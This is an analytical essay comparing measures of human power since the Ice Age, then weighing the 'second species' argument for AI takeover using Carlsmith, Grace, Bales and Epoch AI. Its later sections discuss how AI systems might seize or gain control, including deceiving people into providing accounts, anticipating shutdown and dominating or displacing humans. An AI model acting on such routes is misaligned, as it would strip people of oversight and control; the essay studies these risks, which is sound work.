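Deterrence explains part of what happened between 1840 and 2000. Suppose one country can deliver 1,000 nuclear warheads and its rival only 20. If the stronger country attacks first, it might destroy 15 of them, but the other five could still destroy five of the stronger country's cities, and hardly any dispute is worth that. Doubling the larger arsenal raises the ratio from 50:1 to 100:1 but doesn't change this reasoning, because the weaker country only needs enough of its weapons to survive.

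Having more destructive capacity than a rival gives a state more control, as having more money does at an auction, but only up to a point. Once both sides can do unbearable damage, a larger share of the world's destructive capacity gives little extra control. China's declared aim, which Kristensen and Korda quote as "deterring other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China", fits this logic because it requires an arsenal that can survive an attack, not one that matches America's. China has since narrowed the gap anyway. In January 2026 it had about 620 usable warheads and the United States had 3,700, about six times as many.

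The change came before China had the bomb, so nuclear deterrence can't be the whole explanation. Chinese troops intervened in Korea in 1950 and fought American-led forces to a stalemate, with enormous losses, though the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not test one until 1964. By 1950 China had a government that could raise and supply a very large army and was willing to lose hundreds of thousands of soldiers. The Qing dynasty had about 850,000 soldiers in 1800, but Morris says their quality, organisation and supply had already collapsed.

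The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a way to measure this kind of difference in *The Power of Nations* (2018). Most indicators measure gross power, the total of everything a country has. Beckley argued for measuring net power, what remains after a country has fed its people, kept its economy running and maintained order at home. This is the same idea as the spare energy of a kingdom whose people live near subsistence. As a rough proxy, he multiplied a country's total output by its output per head, so a large, poor country does not automatically outrank a smaller, rich one.

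Britain and China are one of his main examples. By Maddison's figures, China's economy in 1870 was nearly twice the size of Britain's, but British output per head was six times as high. Multiplying total output by output per head puts Britain ahead by about 3 to 1, a clear improvement on total output alone. But the same calculation for 1820 favours China by about 2 to 1, and Britain won its first war there only two decades later. The measure accounts for poverty but not for steamships or a badly run army.

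Net power also fails to explain the situation in 2000. By any of the usual figures, the United States was then ahead of China by well over 10 to 1 on Beckley's proxy, yet it could not coerce China as Britain once had. His measure seems better suited to judging who would win a long war than who can coerce whom without one. North Korea is the extreme case. It is very poor, so its score is tiny, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 60 warheads, and much stronger countries are very careful about attacking it. North Korea has gained a great deal of power, but mostly to prevent things rather than to bring them about.

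Even outright victory does not guarantee control. Morris points out that before gunpowder, steppe nomads could often beat any farming state in battle, despite having almost no cities or written records. But those who conquered such states struggled to govern them. An army can burn a province in a week, but doing so destroys the tax base. Collecting taxes from millions of farmers takes officials and a working legal system, which the nomads had to borrow from the people they had defeated.

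The economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction between taking something by force and making someone hand it over by threatening to hurt them. A threat works only if the victim believes that giving in will spare them. Destructive capacity alone lets its owner decide only whether the other side survives. To get anything else, the owner must use it to bargain, and the outcome depends on what both sides want and what each can do in return.

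Other species cannot bargain or retaliate comparably, so spears may have been enough to finish off the mammoths. Better weapons have not always helped. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to clear emus from farmland in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups, as Dupuy's infantry did, and most escaped. The government had more success paying local people a bounty for each bird, and they claimed more than 50,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

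## How far the measures disagree about the size and timing of growth

Estimates of how much human power has grown since the start of the Holocene range from 46-fold, for energy per person in the most developed part of the West (the "Western core"), to about 46,000-fold, for world output. The table compares the main measures. The figures for the Western core come from Morris, and most of the others come from HYDE, Roodman, Krausmann and colleagues, and the Weizmann Institute's work on mammals. A dash marks a missing figure.

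| Measure | Covers | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1800 | 1900 | Latest | Growth factor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person (kcal a day) | Western core | 5,000 | 31,000 | 38,000 | 92,000 | 230,000 (2000) | 46 | Estimates for Rome differ by a factor of two or more |
| Social development index (points) | Western core | 5.45 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 170 | 906 (2000) | 166 | Depends on how one combines the traits |
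| Largest city (people) | Western core | under 500 | 1 million | 0.9 million | 6.6 million | 16.7 million (2000) | over 33,000 | Rome may have had only 500,000 |
| War-making capacity (points) | Western core | 0 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 5 | 250 (2000) | 25,000 since 3000 BCE | 17,000 to 50,000 from rounding alone |
| Information technology (points) | Western core | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 3.19 | 250 (2000) | 25,000 since 3000 BCE | Growth in the 20th century is mostly a guess |
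| Population (millions) | World | 4.4 | 232 | 943 | 1,643 | 8,200 (2025) | 1,900 | Starting figure is between 1 and 20 million |
| Total energy (exajoules a year) | World | 0.038 | – | – | – | 690 (2025) | 18,000 | 4,500 to 90,000, depending on starting population |
| World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | World | 1.6 | about 110 | – | – | 73,600 (2019) | 46,000 | Early incomes are assumed |
| Human share of potential plant growth | World | – | – | – | 13% (1910) | 25% (2005) | 1.9 since 1910 | Nobody knows how much foragers burned |
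| Humans and livestock as a share of land mammal mass | World | 0.2% | – | 80% (1850) | – | 98% | about 400 | Could exceed 3,000, since early herds are disputed |

Errors in the data explain little of this spread, and the choice of measure usually matters more. Even with the highest published estimate of the population in 10,000 BCE, 20 million, world output has grown 9,200-fold, which is 200 times the growth in energy per person. The main exception is the human share of plant growth, for which the data allow an increase since 10,000 BCE of anywhere from less than 250-fold to about 14,000-fold.

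War-making capacity and information technology both grow exactly 25,000-fold, but they match because of the scale. Both start at 0.01, the smallest score Morris records, and end at 250, the highest score possible in 2000. Any other trait that started at the smallest score and on which the West led in 2000 would show the same growth.

### Energy per person on two scales

Energy per person has the firmest figures at both ends, so it is the best case for asking when the growth happened. The share of the growth that came before 1800 is:

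- by amount added: (38,000 − 5,000) ÷ (230,000 − 5,000) ≈ 15 per cent
- by logarithms: log 7.6 ÷ log 46 ≈ 53 per cent

On the first calculation, nearly all the growth is recent. On the second, foragers and farmers achieved slightly more than half of it. The second seems closer to what capacity means, because an extra 5,000 kcal a day doubled what a forager had and could have provided a proper house and a store of tools, but would make little difference to an American in 2000.

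Even on a logarithmic scale, the growth was far from steady. If energy per person grew at a constant percentage rate from each of Morris's dates to the next, it reached the logarithmic halfway point in about 1734. The first half of the growth took more than 11,700 years and the second half took 266. About 48 per cent of the logarithmic growth came before 1 CE, 5 per cent in the next 1,800 years and 47 per cent after that. On a linear scale, the halfway point came in about 1927.

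That long pause depends on the disputed figure for Rome. The table shows average yearly growth in energy per person calculated both with Morris's figure of 31,000 kcal and with 12,000 kcal, which is closer to what Smil's estimate of Roman firewood suggests.

| Period | Rome at 31,000 kcal | Rome at 12,000 kcal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.018% | 0.009% |
| 1 CE to 1800 | 0.011% | 0.064% |
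| 1800 to 2000 | 0.90% | 0.90% |

With the higher figure, growth slowed after Rome and then became about 80 times faster. With the lower figure, growth sped up in both later periods, and the last increase in speed was only 14-fold. The 53 per cent is the same with either figure, because it depends only on the figures for 10,000 BCE, 1800 and 2000.

Morris argues from his index that social development, on a logarithmic scale, has risen almost all the time since the Ice Age, at an exponential rate that itself increased. He therefore sees the growth since 1800 as an extreme case of a pattern thousands of years old, not as a complete break. His Western scores fit this pattern only up to Rome. From 1 CE to 1800 the total rose by only 17 per cent, and for much of that time it was below the Roman level. The low Roman figure that he rejects would support his reading better.

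### Weapons, cities and population

The choice of scale matters even more for war-making capacity. On a linear scale, only 0.2 per cent of the West's growth after 3000 BCE came before 1800, compared with 39 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

Rome's military rise and collapse are too small to see on Morris's linear graph of Western war-making capacity up to 2000. They are still invisible if the graph stops in 1900, but the fall after Rome's peak becomes obvious if it stops in 1800.

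The logarithmic share is more informative but also more sensitive to guesses. Morris says his index would change little if war-making capacity grew 25-fold in the 20th century instead of 50-fold, but the share of logarithmic growth before 1800 would rise from 39 to 45 per cent. His highest plausible ratios, 20-fold for the 19th century and 100-fold for the 20th, would cut it to 25 per cent. On a linear scale, the share stays below 0.5 per cent in all these cases.

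The next table extends the comparison to every measure with a usable figure for 1800.

| Measure | Growth factor before 1800 | Growth factor since 1800 | Share of amount added before 1800 | Share of logarithmic growth before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Western city (from 500 people) | 1,800 | 19 | 5% | 72% |
| World population | 214 | 8.7 | 11% | 71% |
| Energy per person, Western core | 7.6 | 6.1 | 15% | 53% |
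| Social development index, West | 9.3 | 18 | 5% | 44% |
| War-making capacity, West (from 3000 BCE) | 50 | 500 | 0.2% | 39% |
| Information technology, West (from 3000 BCE) | 29 | 860 | 0.1% | 33% |

All six measures show much the same history on a linear scale, with at least 85 per cent of the total increase in each coming after 1800. But the linear scale hides a difference in timing that appears on a logarithmic scale, where most of the growth in population and city size came before 1800 and most of the growth in weapons and information technology came after.

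### Why the measures part after 1800

Some measures could not grow much after 1800 because they are shares, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Humans and their domesticated mammals already made up 80 per cent of the mass of land mammals in 1850, so that share could rise by at most a quarter. The ratio of their mass to that of wild land mammals has no such limit. It has grown nearly 14-fold, from about 4 to 1 in 1850 to about 55 to 1 today, while the share has risen from 80 to 98 per cent. For a share, the date when it passes one half may be more useful than its growth factor. Humans and their domesticated mammals passed half the mass of all mammals, on land and at sea, in the mid-19th century. By Doughty's estimate, people's share of the plant growth that people and wild mammals consume also passed one half in the mid-19th century.

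Other measures are per person, so they leave out population growth. World population has grown almost ninefold since 1800, while energy per person in the Western core has grown by less.

City size and war-making capacity also differ from energy because, Morris argues, both respond steeply to small gains in energy. He identifies a series of thresholds, with settlements beginning to grow noticeably at around 7,000 to 8,000 kcal per person per day and the first cities appearing in both East and West at roughly 11,000 to 12,000. Cities of 100,000 people needed a little over 20,000 kcal, cities of 500,000 to a million about 27,000, and cities of several million about 45,000.

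In China, energy per person rose by only 13 per cent between 500 and 1000 CE, from 26,000 to 29,500 kcal, while the largest city grew from 200,000 people to a million. The difference is easier to explain if most of the energy went to everyday needs. If food, fuel and other everyday needs took 25,000 kcal per person, the amount left for feeding and running a capital would have grown from 1,000 to 4,500 kcal, more than fourfold. A small fall in energy per person would likewise cut this surplus sharply. Between 1200 and 1400, energy per person in the East fell by about 5 per cent and the largest city lost half its people.

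The argument is weaker for weapons. Morris says that war-making capacity surged once energy passed 100,000 kcal, but in his figures it grew nearly fourfold between 1500 and 1800, while energy rose only from 27,000 to 38,000 kcal. It then grew tenfold in the 19th century, and energy had still reached only 92,000 kcal by the end of that century. Better guns and better-organised armies probably explain more of this growth than extra fuel does.

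The traits grew most unequally in the 20th century. Morris reports that energy per person "merely doubled" (his figures give a factor of 2.5), while city size quadrupled, war-making capacity grew 50-fold and information technology 80-fold.

The larger numbers are all questionable. The fourfold growth in city size seems to compare London in 1900 with Tokyo in 2000. Within the Western core, the largest city grew from London's 6.6 million to New York's 16.7 million, or 2.5-fold, the same as energy. The figure for war-making is a guess, and so is most of the growth in the information technology figure, since the score for reading, writing and arithmetic rose only about 1.6-fold. Weapons and communications surely improved more than 2.5-fold, so the traits did diverge, but it is uncertain by how much.

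Some of the gap would remain even with perfect data. War-making capacity is the product of several factors, such as the number of soldiers and how fast they fire. If four such factors each grow 2.7-fold, their product grows about 50-fold. Energy per person is a single quantity, so it will usually grow more slowly than a product of several improving factors.

### Six curves on one chart

Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* looks instead for what several measures have in common. It charts six from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Muehlhauser included war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast.

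All six curves are nearly flat for almost 2,800 years and bend sharply soon after 1800. World life expectancy, for example, varied by perhaps five years before industrialization and then rose by about 36. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history, good or bad, was remotely as large. He could find no lasting effect on any of the curves even from the Black Death. He finds it plausible that industrialization was the main cause of the bends, but thinks this would be hard to prove.

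Muehlhauser set out to measure human well-being, and only some of his curves track power. Energy capture and war-making capacity track it, and output per person does to some extent. Life expectancy and poverty mainly show how well people live. The spread of democracy changed who makes decisions within a society, which doesn't necessarily increase what the society can do. Power and well-being may even have moved in opposite directions. The blog Cold Takes says the thin evidence from before 1700 mostly suggests that incomes and technological abilities were rising slowly, while health, nutrition and human rights were not necessarily improving. It also guesses that life became noticeably worse when farming began. If so, the first farmers gained power as a group while most of them lived worse.

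A second objection is that Muehlhauser assumed some of the flatness. He drew life expectancy and the share of people above extreme poverty as slowly rising lines before modern records begin, and he set democracy at zero before 1800 because his source starts in that year. The early incomes come from DeLong, who inferred them from population growth. Energy and war-making capacity come from Morris and cover only the core regions. Muehlhauser discloses all of this except DeLong's method, and the assumptions are reasonable in themselves. But he finds it remarkable that the six measures move together when they could have varied independently, and three of them could not do so before 1800 because he had assumed their values. The agreement after 1800 is much better evidence because it rests on real data.

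The bend itself is well established. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a reply to Muehlhauser, agrees with him about the "sheer magnitude" of the change in living conditions. The bend also appears on a logarithmic scale, since energy per person in the Western core grew by about 0.02 per cent a year from 1000 BCE to 1800 and by 0.9 per cent a year afterwards.

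The starting date matters more. Energy per person in the Western core grew fourfold between 10,000 and 1000 BCE, and a chart that begins in 1000 BCE omits that growth. Only 26 per cent of the logarithmic growth in energy per person since 1000 BCE came before 1800, half the share for the whole Holocene. Muehlhauser names the agricultural revolution as perhaps the best rival to the industrial one, but says little about it because the data on well-being at that time are so limited.

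## The argument from human dominance to AI dominance

Humans' total energy use, a measure of their power, grew 18,000-fold during the Holocene while their brains hardly changed. This complicates the second species argument about AI, which attributes human dominance over other animals mainly to intelligence, because intelligence can't be the whole explanation for that growth in power.

### Four steps and two kinds of power

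AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* states the argument roughly as follows ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent):

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. The main reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will come to exceed those abilities.
4. Humans will therefore lose control over the future, which will lose most of its value.

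*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a version with a milder conclusion. On this version, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. If chimpanzees had been able to choose whether to create humans, they should have been careful, and humans should likewise be careful about creating agents more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

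Dominance in step 1 means control over others. AI Impacts explains it in terms of land, saying that when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it. The evidence for this is very strong for large land mammals and much weaker for insects and microbes. Such exceptions don't undermine the argument, because it depends only on some clear cases of one species deciding the fate of another.

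Step 2 gives a cause, but it is less clear whether that cause is supposed to explain people's capacity or their control over others. Carlsmith begins with capacity, citing Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, and only later turns to control, with the chimpanzees. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts with control, arguing that tigers and gorillas are stronger than people but depend on them for survival. Capacity and control need separate evidence, because people could have built Tokyo even if there had been no other animals to dominate.

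Step 3 is about abilities and makes no direct claim about power. By "intelligence" Carlsmith means being good at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He deliberately excludes broader meanings, such as the ability to achieve objectives. This is sensible, because with that meaning step 2 would be close to true by definition and step 3 would assume most of the conclusion.

Carlsmith expects AI to be able to exceed human abilities because the brain has physical limits that computers do not. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. But AI Impacts points out that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but this gives it no power over people. The AI researcher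 Richard Ngo avoided this problem in 2020 by referring only to the tasks through which humans keep control. The conclusion then follows more easily, but it is harder to show that AI will surpass people at those tasks than at reasoning in general.

Step 4 returns to control over others. It also adds a claim about value, which requires a further premise about what AI systems would do with their control.

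### The same brain with 18,000 times the energy

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is a form of capacity. It argues that modern people are more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge, tools and technology, since their brains and the rest of their biology have changed little. It concludes that intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about, and that people can use AI to extend their own abilities, as they have with earlier technologies.

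Human brains may even have shrunk. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 skulls of humans, their ancestors and fossil apes and dated a decline to the last 3,000 years. Their estimated rate implies a loss of about 11 per cent, which they tentatively attribute to people storing knowledge outside their heads and making decisions in groups. In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) object that only 23 of the skulls date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while more than half fall into the most recent 100-year interval. When they averaged the skulls from each century, the decline disappeared, and they concluded that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years. The sample looks too sparse to date a decline so precisely, though other researchers have also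 reported smaller brains in the Holocene.

Neither side thinks brains grew. Skulls show only brain size, so brains could have become better wired without leaving evidence, but power has recently grown too fast for that to explain much of the growth. The Western core's sixfold rise in energy per person after 1800 took about eight generations, far too few for evolution to have made people much cleverer. Schooling gave many more people skills such as reading and arithmetic, but those skills are part of what earlier generations worked out and passed on.

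Accumulated knowledge, larger numbers and better organisation must therefore explain most of the growth in capacity since 10,000 BCE.

Control over other species has a different history. Hunters probably wiped out many of the largest land mammals tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, which chimpanzees never came close to doing. David Chapman, whom a commenter quotes beneath the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. That is a reasonable description of capacity, at least if measured by energy, but not of control over other species. The hunters also relied on weapons, fire and techniques learned from others, so early human control is not evidence for the power of unaided intelligence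 either.

### A constant can still be a cause

The inference from unchanged brains has a serious weakness. Suppose two people each put one coin in a bank, and one account earns 1 per cent interest a year while the other earns nothing. After 1,000 years the first account holds about 21,000 coins and the second still holds one. The constant interest rate can't explain why the first account grew more in one century than in another, but it completely explains the difference between the two accounts.

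Human brains could have played the same role as the interest rate. Because they stayed constant, they did not cause power to grow faster after 1800, but they may still be the reason why humans, unlike chimpanzees, accumulated anything at all. The second species argument is about this difference between species, so it can still hold given the Holocene record.

Some evidence suggests that a distinctive kind of mind came first. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that modern humans, unlike any earlier species, break experience down into mental symbols and recombine them to imagine how the world might be. On this account, the ability made elaborate planning possible and enabled modern humans to eliminate their closest relatives. Brain size was apparently not the decisive difference, since a group of ten late Neanderthals had an average brain volume of 1,567 millilitres, compared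 with 1,499 for modern humans of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age.

The crucial ability may have been narrower than general intelligence. A commenter on the forum essay summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that humans differ from other animals in how well they learn from one another. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and in games where the best strategy is to act at random. But people copy what others show them, so discoveries remain in use after the discoverer dies. Population size matters too, and Henrich describes isolated societies that lost complex skills, such as boatbuilding, when their populations became too small.

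Step 2 therefore seems right if it means that humans needed unusual minds to become dominant, but wrong if it means that power increases in step with an individual's intelligence. If power depends on the ability to build on others' knowledge, an AI system that could do so quickly might achieve much more than a cleverer one that could not.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Katja Grace, who wrote most of AI Impacts' page on the argument, also criticizes it. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of Alice and the many people who lived between them, and from living in a society that can coordinate millions of people, and has little to do with his own intelligence.

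Grace adds that intelligence brings only modest advantages within a society. She cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ. One could reply that humans are too similar in intelligence for us to learn much from such comparisons. Grace answers that the best and worst human chess players differ greatly in skill. But practice explains much of that gap, so it is weak evidence about how much people differ in general intelligence.

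Her argument is more convincing on what one intelligent system could do alone. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person should not be expected to outdo an effort of that size, because it would replace only one contributor.

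The obvious reply is that AI systems don't have to work alone. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a trained AI system could take minutes. If someone can run 100,000 copies, the comparison with a single scientist no longer applies. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily surpass people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that her objection may therefore leave them just as likely to outperform humans. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran enormous plants, which copies of a program can't do without machines or people to act for them.

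In Grace's account, the AI case also differs from the human one in who has access to the accumulated knowledge. Humans never shared theirs with chimpanzees, which could not have used it. AI systems start with knowledge that humans recorded, and Grace expects that moderately superhuman systems would mostly add to the same stock, because people would own them and sell what they produce. If so, the knowledge that made humans dominant over other animals would not automatically make AI dominant over humans, since both would have access to it.

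That depends on people being able to keep up. A commenter on the forum essay compares living among much faster AI systems to being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After only a few such days, the new developments would be overwhelming. Even if people could inspect everything, they would be unable to use most of it in time.

Grace also argues that a newcomer's power depends on what society lets it do. An AI system that cannot own property, vote or hold a job is at a disadvantage however clever it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a similar argument and replies that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets without waiting for people to give it dangerous facilities, and would foresee attempts to switch it off. This reply works for a system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, which is how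 the paper defines superintelligence. It is less persuasive for the somewhat superhuman systems that Grace mainly has in mind, because even trading requires an account, which the system would have to persuade or deceive someone into providing.

Grace also argues that the case for AI takeover proves too much, because much of it applies equally to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people do not usually expect them to end human control. Carlsmith answers this well by pointing out that corporations consist of humans, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them to some degree. A corporation made up entirely of AI systems would have neither constraint.

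### Do smarter animals dominate less smart ones?

If intelligence generally led to dominance, we would expect to see this among other animals. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that the usual comparison between people and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees do not control the leopards and lions they live alongside, and quite often die in encounters with them. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general tendency for the smartest animal in an area to control the others. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice, and Grace about elephants and gnats.

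These examples also weaken a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quotes, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. More intelligent things rarely control less intelligent ones either. Most species do not control one another at all, so we should expect few cases of a less intelligent species controlling a more intelligent one.

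*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) extends the comparison over much longer periods. Birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, but large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction, because large brains bring longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small size, a varied diet and burrowing helped animals survive, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the factors. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 1,500 times as long as modern humans.

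This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence helps a species last, but a species can survive without controlling others, as horseshoe crabs did when they outlived the dinosaurs. The disadvantages that Klotz describes also don't apply to AI, because copying a program doesn't require pregnancy. But Klotz also points out that humans are the only species to have created serious threats to their own existence, which is a reason to doubt that an intelligent species would stay dominant.

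The forum essay suggests that humans are separated from chimpanzees by a threshold and not simply by a higher position on a scale. Animals below the threshold compete by strength, speed and numbers, and a little extra intelligence makes little difference. A species above it wins against those below. Commenters suggest that the threshold was the accumulation of knowledge, better weapons, or shelter and stored food. Whether another threshold exists above humans is an open question, and according to the essay there is no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that it does.

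One commenter thinks no such threshold is possible, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't. Humans already do, so on this view AI could only accumulate it faster.

But a difference in speed might be enough. The best evidence comes from conflicts between human societies, which are all above the threshold. Britain forced concessions from China in the 19th century with an advantage in technology and organisation, but not in brains. A group of AI systems could presumably gain the same kind of advantage over people without a qualitatively new kind of mind. Such an advantage does not guarantee control, however, as China's later relations with the United States show.

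Another commenter doubts that the smarter side wins even in direct confrontations. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both die. A driver can force a rational opponent to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, which takes no great intelligence. The example applies wherever both sides can seriously harm each other. Chimpanzees can't threaten humanity in this way, but people might be able to threaten AI, at least for as long as AI systems need power stations and data centres that people can shut down.

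### What else has to be true

Even if all the premises about intelligence hold, a gain in capacity for AI does not by itself mean a loss of power for humans. Bales sets out what would have to be added, beginning with three ways in which people could lose power:

- **Domination:** AI systems exercise illegitimate control over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives.
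- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines AI systems settling the rest of the galaxy and leaving Earth to humans, perhaps because human weapons make Earth too dangerous to take. People could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened afterwards.

AI systems might deliberately seek control over people because human labour could be useful to them and because humans could switch them off or build rivals. Both reasons apply only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Systems that are too weak could not take control, while very strong ones would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone at some point. But the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough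 to control humanity might already be too strong to need to.

Even within the zone, trade could take fewer resources and be safer than force, because attacking people invites retaliation, possibly with the help of other AI systems. Humans never had the option of trading with other animals, which cannot make agreements, so the history of human dominance is a poor guide to whether AI systems would trade or fight.

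However, a party that is too weak to threaten a stronger one and too unskilled to work for it is not necessarily safe. Once farmers had tractors, they no longer needed most of their horses and did not keep feeding them. Bales acknowledges that if people have nothing to offer AI systems, the systems lose one reason not to harm them.

AI systems could also disempower people by taking the resources people need, without trying to control them. People have harmed most wild mammals in this way. For example, a farmer ploughs up grassland without wanting to control the animals that grazed there. Bales's argument about this kind of disempowerment does not require a Goldilocks zone.

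How many resources AI systems would take depends largely on their goals. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, while a system whose goal is to keep getting more money, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. Bales calls the second kind of goal "broadly scoped" and considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals. He also notes that many systems with modest goals might together take as much as one system with a broadly scoped goal. Human history makes this easy to believe, since people together have appropriated a quarter of the world's potential plant growth without any farmer intending it.

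Bales's list of further premises has ten items:

| Subject | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Goals | Some AI systems pursue goals; some of these goals are broadly scoped; people lack enough control over them; the goals give the systems reason to seek power |
| Ability to gain power | Some of these systems are much more capable than people at relevant tasks; they outnumber people; people willingly hand them a lot of power |
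| Circumstances | A Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than cooperation; the systems gain capacity in ways that reduce people's power |

The full set of ten is neither necessary nor sufficient for human disempowerment. Bales considers the existing arguments for the more extreme versions speculative and is sceptical of an AI takeover.

The comparison with other species helps us assess only a few of these premises. It shows that a more capable species can displace others without meaning to, which supports the last premise. It provides no evidence about what goals AI systems will have. On one premise, the comparison probably makes AI dominance look harder than it would be. No other species handed humans power, so humans had to acquire it themselves, which took tens of thousands of years. But people may give AI systems control of companies or weapons because doing so is useful.

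Carlsmith thinks the most important weakness in the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI. He treats whether this control will be good enough as a separate question. His own case for concern therefore does not depend on this comparison. Its six premises include that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand power, and that it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that merely look safe enough to use. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

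## Which measure of power fits AI

AI is still small when measured by energy use. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Most of the data centres' electricity went to ordinary services such as email and video streaming. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts this at 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity and 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its primary energy. These figures are uncertain. S&P Global's estimate for all data centres, which includes cryptocurrency mining, is about 60 per cent higher.

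Using 155 TWh in a year means drawing about 18 gigawatts on average, about 15 times what everyone alive in 10,000 BCE captured. It is unclear what this implies about AI's power, because the measures were designed for people and animals and mean something different when applied to software. The table gives the nearest AI counterpart of each measure.

| Measure of human power | AI counterpart | What the translation loses |
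|---|---|---|
| Energy per person | Energy per running system | A person is a natural unit, a running system is not |
| Population | Number of copies | People have separate goals, while copies may share the same ones |
| Human share of plant growth | AI's share of electricity or chips | People took their share, but they give AI its share |
| Biomass | Installed hardware | A cow stays a cow, but a chip can run a different system tomorrow |
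| Destructive capacity | Harm that AI systems could direct | Bombs have a yield, but this harm depends on what AI can get access to |
| Social development index | Composite score on tests | Test scores leave out resources and organisation |

### Counting copies

Bales points out that it is unclear how to count AI systems. A company can run the same trained model in a million conversations at once, which could count as one system or a million.

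Counting in units of human work avoids this problem but creates others. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. (A token is a short piece of text, often a single word.) A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 produced as many tokens as about 80 million people. But it needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, so it did the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000 people.

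Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The highest and lowest estimates from the three methods differ by a factor of 800, for one company in one year. By comparison, published estimates of the number of people alive in 10,000 BCE differ by a factor of 20.

Energy per running system is just as hard to determine. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model at the end of 2025, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second if each request was fairly short, or 500 million if each included 128,000 tokens of input, as an agent's might. The chips could have served between 14 million and 570 million users at once at 35 tokens a second each, the slowest speed the calculation allows.

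These chips supplied about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. If these chips needed 40 per cent of that, which is probably too high because they are more efficient than older ones, each conversation would use between 21 and 840 watts. Morris estimates that a forager captured about 240 watts and an American 11 kilowatts. So an AI system running one conversation might use less than a tenth as much energy as a forager or more than three times as much, depending on how much it has to read.

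The testing company Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by the number of agents it can support per megawatt, which is the inverse of energy per agent. When this number rises, energy per agent falls. If we interpreted energy per agent the way Morris interprets energy per person, the improvement would look like a decline in power.

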